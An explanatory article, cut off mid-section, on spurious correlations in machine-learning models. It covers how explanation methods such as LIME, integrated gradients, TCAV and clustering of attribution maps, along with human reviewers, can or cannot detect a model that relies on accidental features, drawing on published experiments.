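# Human feedback as a check on whether AI systems predict for the right reasons

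## What it means to predict for the right reasons

A machine-learning model learns patterns that link inputs, such as X-ray images, to labels, such as "disease" or "no disease". Some of these patterns come from the condition that the label describes, while others only happen to accompany it in the training examples. A model that relies on an accidental pattern can give correct answers while the pattern holds and then fail when it stops. Human feedback is one way to catch such a model. A human reviewer looks at what the model's outputs depend on, judges whether that is a legitimate basis for them, and rejects or corrects the model if it is not.

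Researchers often call the problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans in Germany as an animal that could calculate, read and tell the date by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported experiments showing that the horse could do none of these things. When he tested it with numbers on cards, 98% of its answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of trials when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the horse tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when the taps reached the number they expected, which made it stop. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed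 bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14.

In the usual demonstrations, the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view. The horse would have tapped the same number of times whether it was doing the sum or watching the questioner, so another hundred correct answers would not have shown which it was doing. Pfungst got his result by arranging trials in which the two methods would produce different numbers of taps.

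### Spurious features and test accuracy

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital's tag on a radiograph of a hand. The tag has no bearing on the patient's age, but if most images of one age group carry it, a model that predicts age can learn to look for the tag and ignore the bones. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, discuss a 2018 study of pneumonia detection by Zech and colleagues, in which the model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, which helped the model predict how common the disease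 was.

An invented case with round numbers makes the difficulty plain. A hospital has 1,000 radiographs, and half of them show disease. A tag appears on 95% of the diseased images and on 5% of the healthy ones. Consider the rule "tag means disease":

| | Tag present (rule predicts disease) | No tag (rule predicts healthy) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 475, right | 25, wrong |
| Healthy | 25, wrong | 475, right |

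The rule labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, or 95%. At a second hospital, where half the patients also have the disease but no image has a tag, the same rule labels everyone healthy. It scores 50% and misses every case of disease.

Developers usually test a model on images that they set aside before training. If they draw those images at random from the same hospital, the tag accompanies disease as often as it did in training, and the rule again scores about 95%. A larger test set from that hospital would only measure the 95% more precisely. A model that relied on the bones and reached 90% would score lower, although, unlike the tag rule, it would keep working at other hospitals. The test results do contain a clue, since all 50 errors fall on images where the tag and the diagnosis disagree, but developers would find it only if they thought to sort the errors by tag.

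Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while working very differently inside, and that researchers often discover flaws in how models work by chance or intuition. One of their examples is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Popular datasets for this task allowed models to predict the right label from only one of the two sentences.

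### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues measure how strongly a model relies on a given spurious feature by adding the feature to inputs that lack it. Let f be the model, c the spurious feature, and j the class that c accompanied in training. For an input x without the feature, the spurious score is

**P( f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j )**

This score is the probability that adding the feature to an input the model had put in another class switches the prediction to class j. In the hospital example, 500 images have no tag, and the rule classifies all of them as healthy. If we add a tag to each, the rule classifies all 500 as diseased, so the score is 500/500 = 1. A model that ignores the tag scores 0. A model that uses both the tag and the bones scores 0.6 if the tag flips 300 of the 500 predictions. In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues treated a score above 0.85 as reliance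 on the feature and a score below 0.1 as its absence, so a model at 0.6 would belong to neither group.

The score describes the model, so it can differ from the table above, which describes the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied text classifiers trained on a large collection of sentence pairs. In that collection, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86), but a model trained on it does not necessarily use the word. *UNMASK* tested this by editing suspect features out of the sentences while keeping the meaning, then recording whether the prediction changed. After training on the same data, a model called BERT depended on nine of the ten candidate features, and a similar model called RoBERTa depended on six.

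Developers can compute a spurious score only for a feature that someone has already named. The score can confirm a suspicion about hospital tags, but it will not reveal the tags to a developer who has never noticed them.

### Why someone has to judge

Suppose the hospital's records are a spreadsheet with two columns. One records a lesion in the bone and the other records the tag, and each feature is present in 95% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones. No calculation on the columns can show which is which, because the difference lies in what they stand for. Adebayo and colleagues therefore leave it to people with expertise in the task to decide whether a feature is spurious.

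Collecting more varied data often works, since the lesion would still predict disease across ten hospitals and the tag would not, but someone must then judge which hospitals to include. As Bell and Wang point out, every correlation fails under some conditions, so saying that a feature should "generalise" means nothing until somebody specifies where. Causation is not a sufficient guide either. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. A statistician would call the correlation between them spurious, yet a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well.

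Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers object to in spurious correlations. In 44% of the papers the objection was that the correlation fails to generalise, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. A paper could raise more than one objection. Only 4% relied on a causal definition. The same feature can be spurious by one of these standards and not by another, so a reviewer has reason to choose one before looking at any model. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, notes that people use context too, and treats reliance on a feature as a problem when that feature alone can trigger a class with the object absent. The tag rule has this problem whenever it labels a healthy, tagged patient as diseased.

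It is now less certain that the judge must be human. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose the suspect features, with no human annotation. On a collection of online comments, a classifier corrected using these proposals reached 70.1% accuracy on the group where it did worst, the same as a version that used hand-labelled groups. The knowledge still came from outside the training data, through the language model's general knowledge of language and the researchers' instruction to look for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. That is probably enough for well-studied problems such as sentence inference, where the model found biases that people had already documented. A language model would have less relevant knowledge of one hospital's tagging habits.

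### Two harder cases

Reviewers can easily reject the hospital tag because everyone knows what it is. Suppose instead that a model relies on a faint texture in the bone that no radiologist has ever used. The texture may be an early sign of disease, or it may be a trace of the scanner that the hospital uses for its sicker patients. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. Reviewers who reject every unfamiliar feature will throw out real discoveries, but accepting any feature that predicts well means relying on test accuracy again.

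Experts did not settle such a case with Clever Hans. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager, a zoo director and two professors, observed the horse closely. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands. They found no signals, and also ruled out unintentional signs of the kinds then familiar. That conclusion was correct as worded, because the actual signal was of a kind they did not know to look for. They also ran five tests in which von Osten did not know the number the horse had to work with. Hans mostly repeated the number instead of calculating with it, and the commission noted that a misunderstood instruction might explain the errors. The commission did not run a long series of trials that separated the cue from the answer. For the texture, the equivalent would be to image the same patients on two scanners. Until someone has done that, it is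 sensible to withhold judgment on an unfamiliar feature.

The other difficulty is that removing a feature can lower accuracy even when everyone agrees the feature is spurious. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, trained models to predict from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One model also received a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings. Removing that input lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% among people with earrings and no lipstick, but fell from 95.0% to 84.1% among people with both. Overall accuracy also fell on the other two datasets they tried.

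Their explanation concerns how a model fills gaps in its training data. In a small example, the model must predict y = 2a + 2b, and the spurious feature is s = a + kb, where k is a fixed number. The only training example has a = 1, b = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

- Without s, the model puts weight 2 on a and 0 on b. Its predictions are off by 2 for every unit of b.
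- With s, it puts weight 1 on a and 1 on s. Since s contains kb, the model in effect predicts 2a + kb, and is off by |k − 2| for every unit of b.

Keeping the spurious feature halves the error if k is 1 and doubles it if k is −2. The example contains no information about b, and s provides a guess at b that can be better or worse than zero. The error changes most for groups in which b varies widely.

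This objection to removal is weaker than it may appear. The models learned from few labelled examples (1,000 photographs in the lipstick task), and in an experiment with handwritten digits the gap narrowed as the training set grew. The model with the earrings input was also fragile. When Khani and Liang set that input to whichever value lowered accuracy most, the model's accuracy dropped to 66.7%, while the model without the input stayed at 82.5%. They recovered most of the accuracy lost by removing the input by having the model with the earrings input label 50,000 more photographs, then adding those labels to the training data for a new model without it, which reached 83.2%. But people must still judge the uneven effect on groups, because accuracy figures don't determine whose errors matter more. In their third dataset, of toxic comments, it was also debatable whether the removed features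 were spurious. These were identity terms such as "gay", and some comments were toxic with one such term and harmless with another.

### The steps of the check and where they fail

Human review of a model's reasons has four steps:

1. The model produces an output.
2. Some method produces an explanation, which is anything shown to the reviewer as an account of why the model gave that output. A common kind is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence.
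3. The reviewer judges whether the explanation points to a legitimate basis for the output.
4. The reviewer accepts the model, rejects it, or sends back a correction.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write about human oversight in general. They say its success in catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

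Whether a person can detect that a model predicts for the wrong reasons depends on the explanation they see. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. When the tag drives a prediction, an explanation that highlights the tag is faithful, and a radiologist will see that the reason is wrong. An explanation that highlights the bone instead is plausible but unfaithful, and the radiologist will approve a defective model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in high-stakes decisions, as when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending.

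Reviewers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could tell whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. In practice, plausibility and faithfulness may go together to some extent. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them for explanations written by language models, but the sample was small, and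 another language model rated plausibility.

Two numbers describe a reviewer's capability. The hit rate is the share of defective models that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that the reviewer rejects. Suppose 20 of 100 models rely on a hospital tag and the other 80 are sound. A reviewer who rejects 15 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A reviewer who rejects every model has a hit rate of 100%, which is worthless because the false-alarm rate is also 100%. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. A more suspicious reviewer has higher rates of both hits and false alarms but is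 no better at telling defective models from sound ones. Sensitivity can be low even when the explanation is faithful, and reviewers in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues generally missed spurious features that nobody had warned them about.

The proportion of defective models also matters. If only 2 models in 100 were defective, the reviewer who rejects 75% of defective models and 10% of sound ones would on average reject 1.5 defective models and 9.8 sound ones, so most of the rejections would be mistakes.

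The last step fails when a correct objection doesn't change the model, or changes it in the wrong way. A radiologist who overrules one prediction protects one patient, but the model will treat the next tagged image as before. Usually a developer has to retrain it, so the objection must reach that developer. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Retraining can also make a model rely more on another irrelevant feature. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that had used both hair colour and earrings to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, the model became slightly more sensitive to earrings.

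## What a reviewer is shown, and whether it contains the evidence

A reviewer can object to a hospital tag only if the explanation includes it. Most methods explain a model after training, without changing it. Some score the parts of a single input. Others report how sensitive the model is to a concept the reviewer names, or list the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

### LIME

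Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. It explains one prediction as follows:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random pieces removed, and run the model on each copy.
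3. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which pieces are present, using only a few pieces. The weights in this formula are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear formula g that minimises

**Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²**

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which pieces the copy keeps. The model's output is f(z), and πₓ(z) is how much the copy counts in the fit, which is less for copies that are less similar to x. Suppose an X-ray has three pieces (tag, bone and background), and the model outputs 0.9 for disease when the tag is present and 0.1 when it is not. The formula 0.1 + 0.8 × tag fits every copy exactly, so the tag gets a weight of 0.8 and the other pieces get 0.

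Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation for one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

LIME can assign weight only to the pieces it removes. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch of the image explains the label, because the tone covers all of them. LIME's linear formula may also fit badly if the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the quality of the fit can be measured and shown to the user.

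### Gradients and integrated gradients

A developer with access to the inside of a neural network can score every pixel directly. The simplest score is the size of the gradient, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how fast the output f changes when pixel i changes slightly.

A gradient can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a tag's brightness, t, ranges from 0 to 1, and the model's output is 2t up to a maximum of 1. When the tag is fully bright, a slight change in brightness doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0. But removing the tag would lower the output from 1 to 0.

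*Integrated gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x:

**IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) )/∂xᵢ dα**

In the example, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. Its average is 1, and the tag's brightness changes by 1, so the tag scores 1. The scores of all the pixels always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The scores still depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black mark scores 0 however much the model relies on it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 for every black pixel.

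Two other variants matter for the experiments below. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

### Concepts and training examples

A map of pixel scores shows where something influenced the model, and leaves the reviewer to work out what it was. TCAV, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), starts from a concept instead. To test for hospital tags, a developer collects images with tags and images without them, and records the activity h that each produces in one layer of the network. A linear classifier trained to separate the two sets gives a direction v, which points from "no tag" towards "tag". The sensitivity of class k to the concept is then

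**S(x) = ∇ₕ fₖ(x) · v**

where fₖ is the model's score for class k. A positive value means that moving the layer's activity towards "tag" raises the score. Nobody has to choose the concepts before training, but somebody has to choose them, and a TCAV report on bones and joints has no entry for tags unless the developer thought of tags.

Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning. The question is how the loss on a test example xₜ, meaning the size of the model's error, would change if a training example xᵢ counted for slightly more. The answer is

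**I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)**

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A model with one parameter θ shows how this works. Suppose it predicts the same number θ for everything, the loss is (θ − y)²/2, and training has settled on θ = 5. H is then 1. For a test example with y = 8, a training example with y = 9 has influence −(5 − 8)(5 − 9) = −12. Giving it more weight would pull θ upwards and reduce the error. A training example with y = 1 has influence +12 and would do the opposite.

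Ranking the training set this way gives the reviewer a list of images to look at. If the test image and the most influential training images all have tags, the reviewer has a clue that the model may be relying on the tag, but there may be no such clue when the test image has no tag. The calculation is also unreliable for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues ran it on a linear model trained to imitate the original. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

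### Patterns across many maps

Reviewers usually want to know how a model behaves in general, and a single explanation is weak evidence of that. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) studied a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. A reviewer who inferred that more strongly positive words have attributions at least that high would be right about only 3.1% of them. A rule that was right about 90% of the time had to allow any attribution from −0.01 to 1.

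In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) sorted whole collections of maps by computer. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide the model's output among the input pixels. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Their sorting method, SpRAy, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. It also calculates how clearly the groups separate, which helps a reviewer decide which groups to inspect.

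The researchers applied SpRAy to an older kind of image classifier and a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and found that the classifier used four strategies to recognise horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two relied on a source tag in the corner, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". A deep neural network that also did well on the test images relied on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag hardly affected the network's output.

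People had already seen the source tag on individual maps, where the highlighting was concentrated in the lower left corner. Clustering showed that the model used the tag regularly, not just in a few pictures. The deep network's treatment of aeroplanes is a better example of clustering finding something hidden. The network needed square images, so the developers had padded the borders. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. After clustering pointed to the borders, they changed the padding and found that it strongly affected the output.

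Grouping maps saves the reviewer work, but it can't add evidence that the maps lack. Adebayo and colleagues tried a related method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a candidate concept. The method isolated a hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for a striped pattern and a blurred background.

### Three measures of the evidence

Adebayo and colleagues also measured whether the explanations contained the evidence, before anyone looked at them. They trained defective models, which relied on a spurious feature the researchers had planted, and sound models, which did not. In the main task, the models sorted hand radiographs into five age groups, and the planted feature marked the pre-puberty group. The researchers then compared feature-attribution maps using SSIM, an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. They treated 0.2 to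 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

The table gives the results for plain gradients on the bone-age task.

| Measure | Maps compared | Value that would help a reviewer | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious feature | The defective model's map of an image with the feature, and an ideal map marking only the feature | High | 0.65 | 0.21 |
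| Unknown spurious feature | The defective and sound models' maps of an image without the feature | Low | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | The defective and sound models' maps of an image with the feature | Low | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm that a model relies on a visible feature the reviewer already suspects. They found that the methods could not conclusively reveal reliance on an unknown feature.

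The maps failed to reveal the model's use of blur even when the researchers knew about it. Across four attribution methods and three tasks, similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. The exact figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.70 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even a map that marked the whole background would not show the reviewer whether the model was using its sharpness, its colour or its contents. TCAV also had trouble detecting blur when the researchers tested for it specifically, although it did detect the tag and a striped pattern.

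The numbers support the conclusion about unknown features less clearly. Across the three tasks with the tag, the attribution methods scored 0.32 to 0.42 on this measure, except for guided backpropagation, which scored higher. On the paper's scale, 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity or barely above it. The defective and sound models therefore produced visibly different maps even for images with no tag, which looks like evidence that something was wrong.

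A reviewer could hardly use this evidence, because it depends on comparing the model's maps with those of a sound model trained on the same task. Someone checking a bone-age model before deployment would not have that second model. The three measures also don't show how much the maps of two sound models differ. If two sound models also scored around 0.37, the difference between the maps would have nothing to do with the tag.

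The false alarms are a more serious problem. In a comparison not included in the table, Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely the sound model's map of a tagged image matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. For plain gradients on bone age, the sound model scored 0.56 and the defective model 0.65. With photographs of dog breeds, the sound models scored 0.76 and the defective ones 0.71, so in that task a reviewer who rejected models because their maps highlighted the tag would have been slightly more likely to reject the sound ones. TCAV was less prone to this error.

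### A classifier in place of the reviewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores were a poor guide to what explanations contain. They created two sets of maps for a simple task with shapes. One set came from an ideal method that always highlighted the planted stripe when it should, and the other was random noise. On the unknown-feature measure, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities close to zero between random images, so SSIM evidently depends heavily on how the maps are prepared. Words such as "weak" and "moderate" may therefore not mean the same thing in different studies.

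Instead, they trained a second classifier to do the reviewer's job. For each planted feature, they trained 100 defective models and 100 sound ones. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then classified explanations from the remaining 60 models as coming from a defective or a sound model. An accuracy of 50% would mean that it had extracted no usable information from the explanations.

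With integrated gradients maps, accuracy was 72% to 83% on the dataset of flat shapes and 99% to 100% on the dataset of three-dimensional shapes. On the three-dimensional shapes, it stayed above 98% for images that lacked the planted feature and came from classes that had never appeared with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could use. Accuracy across the two datasets was 68% to 89% with rankings of influential training examples and 57% to 74% with a method that extracts concepts from the network.

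This is good evidence that the maps contain traces of the spurious feature. It doesn't show that they would help a reviewer find a feature nobody suspected, because the second classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on that same feature. A developer who could build such a collection would already suspect the feature and could compute the spurious score directly. The images were also far simpler than radiographs. In 2026, Lee and colleagues still described detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

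### Planted words and planted coughs

Results for text show that much depends on matching the attribution method to the model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which four methods explained the same prediction about a film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score.

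To find out which methods to believe, Bastings and colleagues planted made-up words in part of the training data so that the words determined the label. Sometimes a single word was enough, and sometimes the order of two words mattered. They then confirmed that the models had learned the rule. Models trained with the planted words scored at least 99.7% on test texts whose labels followed it, and models trained on the original data scored 50%. The measure of success was precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were planted ones. The method looked at one top word when one had been planted, and two when there was a pair. These are some of the results for short film reviews, using BERT and an older type of network called an LSTM:

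| Attribution method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The length of the gradient is one of the simplest scores, and some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it cannot be negative. It was the best method for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of each ordered pair. Precision also depended on a method's settings. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length cut precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the datasets. Changing the baseline of integrated gradients from zero to the padding token raised precision on single words from 0.29 to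 0.79 but lowered it on ordered pairs from 0.31 to 0.14.

These figures come from a single training run of each model, and a planted word is about as clear a target as an attribution method could have. Even so, it seems sound for developers to test a method before trusting it on a real model, by planting a feature in a copy of the training data and checking whether the method finds it.

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, did much the same with sound. They added coughs to the clips labelled "happy" in a set of emotional speech recordings. The model's AUC for detecting happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Here, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random happy clip above a random clip of another emotion. To explain a prediction, they cut the clip into tenths of a second, silenced random stretches, and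 ran the model on about 3,000 altered versions, much as LIME does. They then fitted a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, instead of LIME's linear formula. The resulting scores located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance.

Bolaños and colleagues write that such explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know about it. That is plausible for a cough, which anyone can recognise by playing back the highlighted moment. However, their experiment measured only whether the scores fell in the right place, and every clip they explained for this purpose contained a cough. In their example, the cough was also scored as somewhat important to the model trained on the original recordings, though less important than the word "great". They suggest that the cough did affect that model slightly, since its training data probably contained very few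 coughs. If so, the explanation was faithful, and a reviewer would still have to decide how much reliance on the cough is too much.

Someone also has to listen to the clips. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) reduced this work by having AI models describe the important segments in words. A language model then picks out the concepts that recur, and people check the list. On datasets where the researchers controlled which correlations were present, the list reliably included the spurious ones, such as a classifier using laughter to predict applause. Like SpRAy, the method reduces many explanations to a short list, but this list is already in words.

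### Testing a suspicion by changing the input

A reviewer who suspects that a model relies on a feature can test this directly by changing the feature and seeing what the model does, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. The UNMASK editing test of Ravuru and Srivastava does this for text on a larger scale. A language model rewrites the text to remove the suspected pattern, a program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks whether the meaning is preserved. Ravuru and Srivastava count the feature as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. When they audited 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

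The test can rule out a suspected pattern. In two collections of film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "stupid" correlated strongly with the label, but the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns that the researchers could check. This makes sense if the rewriting model replaced one word of praise with another, because a classifier that responds to the praise itself should still give the same answer.

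If a pattern is rare, failing to confirm that a model uses it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't. The strongest correlation in the sentence-pair data was between the label "contradiction" and a pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher with the pattern than without it. UNMASK did not confirm that either BERT or RoBERTa used the pattern, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not carry over to the model. But removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 7.4 points on average, close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which UNMASK did confirm. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test probably had too few cases to detect the effect reliably.

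UNMASK can only find patterns that a short computer program can recognise, which rules out topic and style. A rewrite may change more than the intended feature, and by default the method removes several suspected features at once if they occur together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what any one feature contributes.

Even a clear result shows only that the model uses the feature. In a collection of online comments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. UNMASK lists these words among the spurious features, but many people would consider an insult a good reason to call a comment toxic.

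*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same point about attribution maps. Its example is a group of networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The maps faithfully showed that the networks relied on the markers for the left and right sides of the body, but this looked the same on the maps as reliance on cloudy areas of the lung. The problem was revealed when the networks did worse on images from elsewhere. The paper also considers a harder case, in which the way patients are positioned for the X-ray correlates with the diagnosis at every hospital where anyone can test. A model that relied on positioning would then pass every accuracy check, and a reviewer would need medical knowledge to recognise that positioning is not a sign of disease.

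## Experiments on whether people can spot a model that relies on the wrong feature

People shown an explanation that contains evidence of a spurious feature may not notice the feature, or may notice it and approve the model anyway. To test this, researchers usually train a model to rely on a feature they have planted, show people its explanations, and ask whether they would trust or recommend the model. To measure what the explanations contribute, an experiment also needs reviewers to judge a sound model, which reveals any false alarms, and some reviewers to judge the defective model without explanations, because its predictions alone may reveal the defect. Most of the experiments below lack at least one of these comparisons.

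### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained a simple model to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

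The reviewers were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. The classifier was right on eight, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

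| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

It is hard to say how much of the change came from LIME, because no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Answering the same question a second time gives people a reason to look harder, and both mistakes suggested that the classifier relied on snow. Seventeen of the 27 students distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation. A classifier that gets two photographs in ten wrong is also easier to distrust than the hospital-tag rule, which is right 95% of the time.

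The rise from 12 to 25 in the number of students who named snow is stronger evidence than the fall in trust. The students who named snow at the start had also offered other guesses, and they were much more certain after seeing the explanations. A second look alone seems unlikely to have had such a large effect. But the students never judged a good classifier, so LIME might have made them distrust one of those too.

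In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues included a better model. They started with the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", then trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere. They tested both versions on web pages about Christianity and atheism.

| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | 94.0% | 88.6% |
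| Accuracy on web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

A developer who compared the two classifiers by their performance on the held-out messages would choose the wrong one. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with up to six words for each of up to six messages. They were good at picking the classifier that worked better on the web pages, and they did better still when an algorithm selected a varied set of messages than when the messages were chosen at random.

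These workers had an easier job than most reviewers. They had to choose one of the two classifiers, and they could compare a bad explanation with a better one. A developer checking a new model rarely has a cleaned version to compare it with, because someone must first find the bad words to remove them.

### Dog breeds on planted backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked people to judge models one at a time. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs, the breeds it predicted, and its attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend it for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

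The researchers made the defective model by replacing the backgrounds of the training photographs so that each of ten breeds had its own background. Beagles appeared in a canyon, chihuahuas against a blue sky and Saint Bernards by a waterfall. The photographs shown to participants also had these backgrounds. In a separate test on a model that distinguished birds from dogs, the maps from all 15 attribution methods closely matched a reference map of the planted background. The experiment with people used three of these methods.

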